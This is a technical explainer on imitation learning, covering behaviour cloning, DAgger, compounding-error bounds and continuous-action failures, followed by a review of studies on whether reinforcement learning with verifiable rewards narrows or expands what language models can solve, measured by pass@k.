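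If the expert can always correct a mistake immediately, u is 1, and an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps adds at most 1 to the total loss. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H. For example, a programmer can usually undo a bad edit in a step or two, but nobody can undo the deletion of the only copy of the booking records. DAgger can teach the assistant to repair the first kind of mistake, but it can only make the second kind less frequent.

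DAgger's full guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, one of the policies has an extra loss of at most uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations that training visited. If no available policy can copy the expert in those situations, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a simple linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, using small images of the screen. A controller trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, using one lap per round, the controller almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

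In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings had no examples of what to do when Mario was already next to one. Policies trained with DAgger ran into the same obstacles, received the planner's labels there, and learned to get free.

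Neither game's score was used in training, so DAgger's gains over cloning came from labels for situations the learner had reached. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) observes that interactive imitation methods of this sort neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions. Lacking this information is also a weakness, because if the expert would have turned left, DAgger treats any other action as an error, whether it would have sent the kart slightly wide or off the edge. The paper therefore develops an interactive method that does use costs.

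### Why longer sessions need not mean more loss

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per step. In practice, a developer usually has a fixed number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. Foster and colleagues based their reply to the older theory on this difference. They showed that, for a deterministic expert, cloning can have a loss that grows only in proportion to the horizon, even when the data contain no recoveries.

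A simplified version of the argument needs only elementary probability. Suppose there are M candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. The developer has n demonstrations and keeps a candidate that agrees with every action in all of them. Consider a bad candidate, one that would depart from the expert somewhere in a session with probability at least δ. The probability that it agrees with all n demonstrations is at most (1 − δ)^n, which is less than e^(−δn). The probability that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most M times this. To be 95 per cent sure that none does, it is enough to have

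$$\delta=\frac{\log(20M)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in this formula. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, δ is about 0.017, so the clone follows the expert throughout at least 98.3 per cent of sessions, whether a session has 10 steps or 1,000. Even if it loses all the reward in the other sessions, its expected loss is at most 0.17 over 10 steps, 1.7 over 100 and 17 over 1,000. This bound is proportional to the horizon, even though it assumes that the clone never recovers from a mistake. If the task pays a single reward of 1 at the end, as in the bug-fixing example, the expected loss is at most 0.017 for sessions of any length.

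This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If the chance of departing from the expert during a session is 1.7 per cent, the error rate per step is about 0.17 per cent over 10 steps and 0.017 per cent over 100. The bound multiplies the error rate by H², but the error rate falls as 1/H, so the bound grows in proportion to H. The table showed much faster growth because its error rate was 1 per cent at every horizon.

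The logarithmic loss matters because real policies assign probabilities to actions. Suppose a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 51 per cent at every step. Its most likely action is always right, so a developer who counts mistakes in its top choices finds none. But if it samples its actions, it will almost never get through 100 steps without departing from the expert. The logarithmic loss reflects this because, summed over a session, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability of reproducing all the expert's actions in that session. If the sum averages s across sessions, the clone follows a deterministic expert all the way through with probability at least e^(−s), so it departs with probability at most s. Training with this loss therefore directly lowers a bound on the probability of departing from the expert during a session, which is the quantity the argument depends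 on.

DAgger's expert queries need not improve on this, as Foster and colleagues also argued. Suppose one session in n starts with an unusual kind of bug whose right treatment can't be inferred from other bugs, and the wrong treatment adds 1 to the loss at every step until the session ends. A set of n recorded sessions misses this bug with a probability of about 37 per cent, and so does a DAgger run of n sessions, because the learner doesn't choose which bugs users report. If the learner then guesses between two treatments, the expected loss from this bug is about 0.18 × H/n in either case. Recoverability doesn't help, even if the expert could put things right at any moment, because the learner repeats its error at every step.

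Foster and colleagues also trained clones on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking robot, and on an Atari game, varying the length of the task and the number of demonstrations. For a given number of demonstrations, longer tasks didn't make the clones noticeably worse relative to the reward available. They also trained a language model to produce correctly nested brackets, a simple stand-in for text generation, and took the experiments as evidence that their theory is relevant in practice. A worst-case theorem is about the hardest problem of some type, so these tests are useful evidence that errors don't compound on at least some ordinary tasks, though they can't show that the same is true of tasks with rare and irreversible mistakes.

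### One rule for every step, or a different one for each

Rajaraman and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion four years earlier. They proved that with N demonstrations and |S| possible situations, there are problems on which every imitation method loses at least about

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

up to a constant factor. The result holds for a deterministic expert, and also if the learner can query the expert in N sessions of its own. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate, so DAgger can't beat it in the worst case.

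Both papers therefore agree that expert queries needn't help, but they differ on whether the loss grows with H or with H² because they make different assumptions about the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at each step, so a demonstration of what to do in some situation at step 3 doesn't help with the same situation at step 4. Foster and colleagues get linear growth for policies that share parameters across steps, so that each example helps with every step.

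The simplified argument can be applied to 50 situations with two possible actions in each, where the aim is 95 per cent confidence that the clone departs from the expert in no more than one session in ten. If a single rule covers all steps, there are 2^50 candidates, and the formula gives a requirement of about 380 demonstrations. The requirement rises to about 35,000 demonstrations if each of 100 steps has its own rule, because there are then 2^5,000 candidates. The clone has to learn 100 times as much from each session in that case, which is the source of the extra factor of H in the loss.

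A real policy lies between these extremes. A language model uses the same parameters for every token, but a longer repair may require skills that a short one doesn't, so the number of things to learn can still grow with the horizon.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that it does help if the learner knows exactly how each action changes the situation. A different method can then reduce the growth from H² to at most H^1.5 when the expert is deterministic. This method copies the expert wherever a demonstration exists, and elsewhere chooses actions that keep its distribution of situations close to the expert's. A learner with a good simulator can therefore partly work out how to recover from its mistakes.

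### When the clone can't copy the expert

The linear result assumes that the expert's policy is one of the available policies. In the simplified argument, this ensures that at least one candidate agrees with every demonstration. The assumption often fails. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has different senses or a different body from the human it imitates. Such a learner must make some mistakes whatever its training data, and the paper argues that it needs to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes matter most.

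The error rate per step then has a floor. If two road scenes look identical to the learner but different to the expert, the learner will sometimes choose wrongly, however many demonstrations it trains on. If the error rate stays at, say, 1 per cent, the table's column for a clone that never recovers is again a realistic forecast.

This probably explains some of DAgger's success in the two games. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to contain everything a human driver's steering depends on. In Mario, the planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the clone received only features of the screen. Ross and colleagues blame the clones' lack of progress on recordings that never showed the learner's own errors. That must be part of the explanation, but a clone that could copy its expert exactly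 would not have made those errors, given enough data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that on-policy labels help when the policy is too weak for its task, but weaker evidence that they help large networks.

A second assumption is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert's actions are random, as they effectively are when the demonstrations come from many programmers, matching those actions is no longer enough to identify the right policy, and the clone has to estimate the probability of each action. Foster and colleagues show that if the task also gives reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

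Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the start and follows one of two plans. One earns a point at every step and the other earns nothing. The clone must learn the 50 per cent probability from the logs, without knowing which plan earns points. With 100 demonstrations, its estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so its expected reward over 100 steps differs from the expert's by about 5 points. Reducing the typical difference to 1 point takes 2,500 demonstrations if the task lasts 100 steps, and 250,000 if it lasts 1,000.

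Unlike ALVINN, which was caught in a vicious cycle, the clone never reaches an unfamiliar situation. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the typical difference grows only in proportion to the horizon, but the amount of data needed to keep the difference constant grows quadratically. The clone is also as likely to pick the better plan too often as too rarely, so the error may improve its performance. A developer who wants protection against the unfavourable case still has to collect the additional data.

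### Continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the argument for the linear result does not apply to them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a clone can learn a steering function to within an error of 1/n from n examples and still never produce exactly the expert's command. In the simplified argument, the clone departs from the expert in every session, usually at the first step. Its performance then depends on whether small departures shrink or grow.

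Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Their example involves two possible worlds, each stable when left alone and each with an expert that keeps it stable. The learner isn't told which world it is in.

With one choice of the constants, the state consists of two numbers, x and y. In the first world, x would grow by half at every step on its own, but a rise in x lowers y, which then brings x back down. In the second world, x shrinks in size and changes sign at each step, and y is again added to it. The experts in both worlds cancel y's effect on x, but they respond differently to x itself. Because x is zero throughout the relevant demonstrations, the logs show the experts cancelling y but never responding to x.

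A clone that copies this behaviour also cancels y. In the first world, it has now removed the pull that kept x under control, and it must supply a response of its own. Suppose it adds a multiple a of x. Each step then multiplies x by

- 1.5 + a in the first world
- a − 0.875 in the second

The ideal choice in the first world is a = −1.5, but in the second that would multiply x by −2.375 at every step. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which multiplies the size of x by about 1.19 in both worlds. A one-millimetre departure grows to about 31 millimetres after 20 steps and nearly a metre after 40. Doing nothing would have been safe but would not have copied the expert.

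The general theorem applies to what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. On the hardest problems of this type, the loss when the policy is run for H steps is at least about 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, that factor is about 130. The proof requires the learner to be uncertain about how the system works, because a learner that knew could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

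The theorem applies to any method that learns only from the logs, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. In these problems, adding a reward signal without new data doesn't prevent the exponential growth, because the log still doesn't show what happens when x is not zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues built a version of their hard system and trained several policies on it. As ordinary cloning went on, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in use rose. Random commands did better over time than the learned policies, because they left the system's natural stability intact. However, the system was designed to produce this failure. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues' clones coped with longer tasks.

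Richer policies did better on the hard system. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point and can represent complicated distributions. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by the variety of human demonstrations, but here they helped to copy an expert that always acted the same way in a given state. Action chunking also helped. In this method, the policy chooses several actions at a time, such as four or eight, and doesn't react to the state in between, so the system's own stability has time to reduce the error.

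Memory can help too. Unlike a policy that responds only to the present state, one that has a record of its previous action can identify which world it is in by comparing the result of that action with what each world would have produced.

Better expert data is an alternative to richer policies. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover the possible states widely and smoothly enough. A developer might achieve this coverage by adding random disturbances to the expert's commands, so that the expert has to correct them. The logs would then contain small values of x and the right response to each. Pomerleau's shifted images served much the same purpose.

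None of this is enough if the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on its end. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable, high-dimensional problems on which every policy learned from the logs, even one with unlimited memory, has a loss that grows at least as fast as 2^H times the error on expert data, again up to a ceiling. The learner needs practice in the system or demonstrations that cover more of it.

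### Language models

A language model resembles the learner in Foster and colleagues' theory. It chooses among discrete tokens, so it can match an expert's choice exactly. It uses the same parameters at every step, developers train it with the logarithmic loss, and its context records what it has already done. The exponential result for simple policies therefore doesn't carry over to it directly. But human text comes from many writers, who don't always make the same choice and often know things that the text leaves out. For example, a programmer may have chosen an edit because of a phone call that isn't in any log. A model can't reliably copy a choice when the reason for it is missing from its input, so its error rate may have a floor like the kart controller's.

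There is also a popular argument, often associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that long outputs from language models are bound to fail. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others. The probability that an answer of H tokens is correct is then

$$(1-e)^H$$

If e is 0.001, this is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

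Under its assumptions, the formula correctly gives the probability of an answer with no errors at all. That probability falls exponentially with the horizon even when errors don't compound. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, their expected number grows only in proportion to the horizon. A clone with a 1 per cent error rate that recovers at once has the same 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, but its expected loss is only 1. Whether a single error ruins an answer depends on the task. An arithmetic slip early in a proof may invalidate everything after it, but a clumsy variable name doesn't stop a patch from passing the tests.

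The formula's assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Suppose the bug-fixing assistant misreads one report in ten and then gets a tenth of its tokens wrong, but makes no errors on the other reports. Its average error rate is 1 per cent per token. The formula predicts that a patch of 1,000 tokens would be flawless about once in 23,000 attempts, but the true figure is nine in ten. Clustered errors spoil far fewer answers than the same number of errors spread evenly. Errors can also cluster because they compound, with the first causing the others. The average rate per token is therefore a poor guide both to the share of flawless answers and to whether errors compound.

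The formula's most important assumption is that an answer can never return to the correct set. Suppose instead that each step introduces an error with a probability of 1 per cent when the work is in good order, and that the model finds and repairs an existing error with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. Over a long task, the work is in good order for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.01}\approx 91\%$$

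and this share doesn't fall as the task gets longer. With no repairs, it falls towards zero. For an agent that can rerun the tests, read the error message and edit the file again, the repair rate can matter as much as the error rate.

A clone learns to make repairs if its logs contain them. Finished code in a public repository omits most of its author's false starts, much as ALVINN's training drives never included the edge of the road. Full session logs are better because even careful programmers break things and fix them, but the mistakes they record are the programmers', which may differ from the model's. On-policy distillation addresses this by having a stronger model label the weaker model's own attempts, as the expert does in DAgger. Some robot developers similarly improve cloned policies with the robot's own experience.

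Some errors can't be undone. An assistant that has sent the wrong refund or deleted the only backup may recognise the mistake at the next step, but it can't learn how to reverse the action from a log of expert recoveries. If irreversible errors are independent, the probability of completing a task without one does follow the popular formula. The relevant horizon is then the number of irreversible steps, which may be three in a session of many thousands of tokens.

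## Whether online reinforcement learning narrows or widens what a model can do

After reinforcement learning, a language model usually solves more maths and programming problems on its first attempt than before. Researchers disagree about whether it still does better than the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) when both get many attempts at each problem.

Most experiments on this question use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs code against tests. They compare the model's pass@k before and after this training.

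### How two pass@k curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.3 per attempt and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.

| Attempts | Base, problem 1 | Base, problem 2 | Base, average | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 6 | 88% | 11% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
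| 7 | 92% | 13% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does almost three times as well as the base model on a single attempt. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts and has a large lead at a hundred.

Training does improve the model on the first problem, but this stops affecting the comparison as k grows, because the base model also solves that problem almost every time given ten or more attempts. At large k, the comparison depends almost entirely on problems that at least one of the models rarely solves. A crossing therefore shows that training made some hard problems harder for the model, though the model may have improved greatly on all the others.

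### The base model catches up

The later studies in this debate all respond to an experiment by Yue and colleagues. For maths, Yue's team compared RLVR models released by other groups with their base models, which were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. The six sets of maths problems ranged from the school word problems of GSM8K to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The team ran similar comparisons on programming and on geometry problems with pictures.

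Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together have 95 per cent of the probability.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results also eventually fell behind their base models, although one began nearly 30 per cent ahead.

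The results for individual problems resemble the two-problem example. Training increased the number of Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on nearly every attempt, but also the number it never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained models to see how the effect develops. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. For each, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training had brought out only part of what the base model could already do.

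Several simple remedies failed to close the gap. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training, instead of 8, helped slightly. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's also helped a little, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. In theory, a penalty that weak does almost nothing to preserve variety, but the theory doesn't explain why it would make pass@128 worse.

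The base model may reach some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, the figures were five out of six for the base model, leaving aside one unclear case, and four out of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but the programming results support these findings, since the curves crossed in the same way there and code hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck.

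### Whether the base model would have written the same solutions

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that all of the trained models' lines of reasoning were present in the base models. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses from a base model and 16 from its trained version. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own responses.

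Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can also hide the choices that matter. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens might be ordinary except for one step that the base model would take once in 10,000 times. That step raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent, but it makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to write the solution. Low perplexity therefore shows that a solution is written in the base model's usual manner, but the base model might still almost never produce it.

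Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by *distillation*, which is behaviour cloning with a stronger model as the expert. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much larger R1 model, and the result beat the base model at every k. Imitation therefore widened what the model could do, while reinforcement learning on the same base model narrowed it. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the trade-off view. However, the two methods did not have equal information, because the distilled model could copy solutions from a stronger teacher that had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that the small model could learn new ways of reasoning that its own trial and error had not found.

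### Where the gain on the first attempt comes from

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, appeared to have learned to solve, because it got them wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 60 per cent of them within 4 attempts, 91 per cent within 16 and all 29 within 64.

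The result of 29 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it looks. A problem counted as unsolved if the base model failed a single attempt in which it chose its most likely token at every step. With ordinary sampling, the base model already solved these problems in 23.5 per cent of attempts. The experiment shows that a change from wrong to right on a standard test often means the model has become more likely to solve a problem it could already solve sometimes. It doesn't test problems that the base model almost never solves.

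Some of the improvement may not involve reasoning. In a related experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues scored each response twice, once for a correct answer in the prescribed format and once for a correct answer in any format. A short period of reinforcement learning raised the first score from 5 to 17.5 per cent but changed the second much less. They also raised the first score to 19.2 per cent without training, by strengthening a few internal signals in the base model associated with features such as step breaks and mathematical notation.

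Training for another 2,000 steps raised the score that ignores format from 30 to 41 per cent. The model therefore first learned to format its answers properly, then improved more slowly at getting them right.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Transferring individual choices from the trained model to the base model can show more precisely what training has changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. They tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where training had raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

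In their procedure, both models rank the possible next tokens given the solution so far. If their top-ranked tokens match, the base model samples the next token. If they differ, the procedure inserts the trained model's top-ranked token, and both models continue from there. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent confidence interval: 77 to 109 per cent).

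A few tokens can have this much effect because everything written afterwards depends on them. The hybrid's solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice as long as the base model's. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the benefit came from later choices, which were harder to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", a word the trained model often writes before checking its work, pass@1 fell to 4.5 per cent. When they kept the same opening but inserted the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 was 14.7 per cent, so most of the later benefit depended on the trained model's token.

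People often describe reinforcement learning as sharpening the base model. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea literally, without any training, by sampling from the base model in a way that favours whole responses to which it already assigns high probability. This gave a small improvement on an easier set of problems, but on the AIME it was no better overall than taking the most likely token at each step. The sampler also left more responses without a final answer, so the sampling method may explain some of the failure. But reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions, and a model's most likely solution to a hard problem is often wrong.

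With more attempts, the results were as follows.

| Attempts | Base | Trained | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up here only at 256 attempts, where it leads by less than a third of one problem. Its score is rising faster at that point and might well pull ahead with more attempts, but it catches up later than the base models did in many of the pairs that Yue and colleagues tested.

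At 256 attempts, token replacement scores 6.1 points higher than the trained model, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is similar, but the confidence interval for that lead just includes zero. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole response, with the odds set to give the same pass@1, reached only 61.5 per cent. The advantage therefore depends on combining the models within a single solution.

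The hybrid needs more compute because both models have to run for every token. If that doubles the compute per attempt, 256 attempts from the trained model take as much compute as 128 from the hybrid. The table gives 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.0 per cent for the hybrid at these numbers of attempts, so the hybrid's advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues present the procedure as a way to locate the gain and don't recommend it for practical use.

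The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. The experiment doesn't establish that lost diversity is why the trained model solves fewer problems at large k, because the hybrid differs from the trained model in many other ways and nobody varied diversity alone. It does show that the trained model's own pass@256 can understate the value of what the model has learned.

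### Why failures can't prove that a behaviour is absent

A run of failures only limits how high a model's success rate p can be. Setting the probability of k failures, (1 − p)^k, to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes, which is about 3/k:

- 4.6 per cent after 64 failures
- 2.3 per cent after 128
- 0.3 per cent after 1,024

Suppose training in the two-problem example had lowered the probability of solving the second problem to 0.001 instead of 0. A researcher who gave the trained model 100 attempts at that problem would see no success nine times out of ten. With 5,000 attempts at each problem, the model would almost certainly solve both.

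Sampling settings can also exclude solutions that a model could otherwise produce. A top-p of 0.95 removes the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold at most 5 per cent of the probability. A solution that needs one of those tokens will never appear, however many attempts the model gets. A length limit likewise excludes solutions that are too long.

Measurements at large k also depend on a few lucky attempts. Researchers usually draw n responses, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k for the problem as

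$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of k responses includes a correct one. If a model solves a problem once in 512 attempts, the problem counts as half solved at k = 256. In a set of 30 problems, that one success adds 1.7 points to the score.

An experiment can still show that training raised a model's success rate on a problem from too low to be useful to high enough, or that it did the reverse.

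### From no successes to nearly every one

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of such an improvement. Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write a program that, for example, accepts every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model can't have seen solutions in its earlier training.

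The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100. Since the starting model failed in all 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below 0.025 per cent. The rate may have been above zero, but even with the largest number of attempts per puzzle used in the studies described here, the starting model would not have matched the trained one.

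The algorithm, GRPO, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so a pass-or-fail reward was not enough on its own. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping, while complete solutions were still very rare, and they then switched to rewarding only complete solutions.

For about 450 more steps the success rate stayed below 1 per cent, and then it rose abruptly to almost 100. The first stage probably mattered because it gave training enough successes to reinforce. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5 per cent yields about four successes per step. The starting model would have produced at most about one every six steps, and probably far fewer.

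This fits the discovery view, in which repeated rounds can find a rare solution when partial progress earns a reward. Training the model first on related puzzles also worked, provided they required similar skills. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for this family, but equally difficult ones about reading colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family, partial credit failed as well, and the model never produced a complete solution.

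Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. A model trained on basic versions could often combine skills it had practised separately, solving 60 to 70 per cent of some combined problems, up from almost none. On problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as spotting that a ball's path would repeat exactly, it still solved almost none. Reinforcement learning therefore widened what the model could do, but mostly to problems similar to those it had practised.

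### Competition problems that the base model fails

The gains have been smaller on more familiar material. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected 181 school competition problems that are hard for ordinary open models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each base model, they selected the problems it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The *expansion rate* is the share of those problems that a trained version of the model solved, also with 1,024 attempts at each.

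| Model | Training | Newly solved | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 | 5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 | 8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning, for longer | 11 of 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 66 of 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77 of 116 | 66% |

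The difference between the two kinds of training is large, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't like for like. The distilled models started from different base models, and the reinforcement learning models had already been through distillation before the training that the table measures. The best of the reinforcement learning models, Skywork-OR1, used a higher temperature and a method for keeping its output varied, which may have helped it explore.

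The smallest rates are hard to interpret because the base models' failures were partly bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Given another 1,024 attempts with no training, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even an unchanged copy of the base model could therefore have a positive expansion rate, and readers would need to know that rate before treating 5 per cent as a gain. The benchmark also can't detect narrowing, since it contains only problems that the base model failed to solve.

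### Whether longer training helps

In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about, and that most studies may stop training too soon to see this. According to Sun and colleagues, the expansion appeared on tasks where the base model did badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

The two Nemotron models in the table come from that project. The first solved 9 of the 115 problems, and the second, which had more training, solved 11. That difference could easily be chance, so this benchmark gives little support to the idea that more training alone is enough to widen a model's range in competition maths. It doesn't contradict the result on letter puzzles, which may have been less familiar to the base model and so left more to learn.

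The longer run by Du and colleagues produced better answers, while the one by Yue and colleagues steadily reduced pass@256. These findings are compatible because Du and colleagues measured accuracy without repeated attempts. Longer training can raise first-attempt accuracy while making the model unable to solve some problems that it used to solve once in a hundred tries.

### An agent that can search

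The maths results above are all for models that work from the problem alone. An agent that can look things up may have more to learn from practice, because what it finds in one step determines what it should do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with questions such as "What nationality is the director of this film?", where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

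Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same 200 questions. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on expert searches built from the dataset's own annotations, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct answer. Each version and the base model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this two-step kind, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The base model solved 77 of the questions, the fine-tuned version 73 and the reinforcement learning version 81.

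The comparison with the base model is weaker evidence than it sounds. After reinforcement learning, the model gained five questions and lost one. If each of these six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 14/64, or about 0.22. On maths problems that neither form of training had covered, the reinforcement learning version gained three and lost three, which is a direct indication of how much the results vary by chance.

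Zhai and colleagues found another five-to-one split on simpler questions that need two independent searches. Pooling the two splits gives ten gained and two lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04. This is suggestive, but the results were pooled after they were known.

The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and the reverse happened once. The same calculation gives 22/1,024, or about 0.02. But each method was trained only once, so the difference might not recur in another run. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned version gained three questions and lost seven, which could easily be due to chance.

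Reinforcement learning also kept more variety than fine-tuning here. Across 64 attempts at a question, the base model used an average of about 40 different search sequences, the reinforcement learning version about 45 and the fine-tuned version about 15. Evidently, a small set of uniform demonstrations can narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does. The two methods differed in both data and training signal, so the result doesn't show which of those two caused the difference in variety.

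Zhai and colleagues describe the gain over the base model as an expansion of what the agent can do at any number of attempts, but a test with 64 attempts can't establish that. They attribute the gain to training that shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had. If so, the base model would probably solve the five extra questions with more attempts.

The single-attempt results are also odd, because the reinforcement learning version was right 33.5 per cent of the time and the base model 36.3 per cent, even though training had rewarded success on each attempt. The trained version beat the base model only from about four attempts onwards. A model could produce this pattern without learning a new skill if its attempts became more varied but no more accurate.

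### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that, with 1,024 attempts, many base models already solve nearly every question in popular sets such as MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. With so many attempts, these sets can show losses from training but almost no gains. The factory puzzles could show only gains, because the starting model solved none of them. Measuring both properly requires problems with a wide range of difficulty, and a count of how many the model gained and lost the ability to solve.

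Gains also depend on whether training ever produces a success to reinforce, and that depends on how often the starting model comes close. Sun and colleagues used a family of similar puzzles, so a discovery on one helped with the rest, and they could give partial credit for each test a program passed. A maths problem with a single final answer has no such tests, and checking the intermediate reasoning takes a lot of resources. In a large mixed collection, a very hard problem may also come up too rarely for an occasional success to have much effect.

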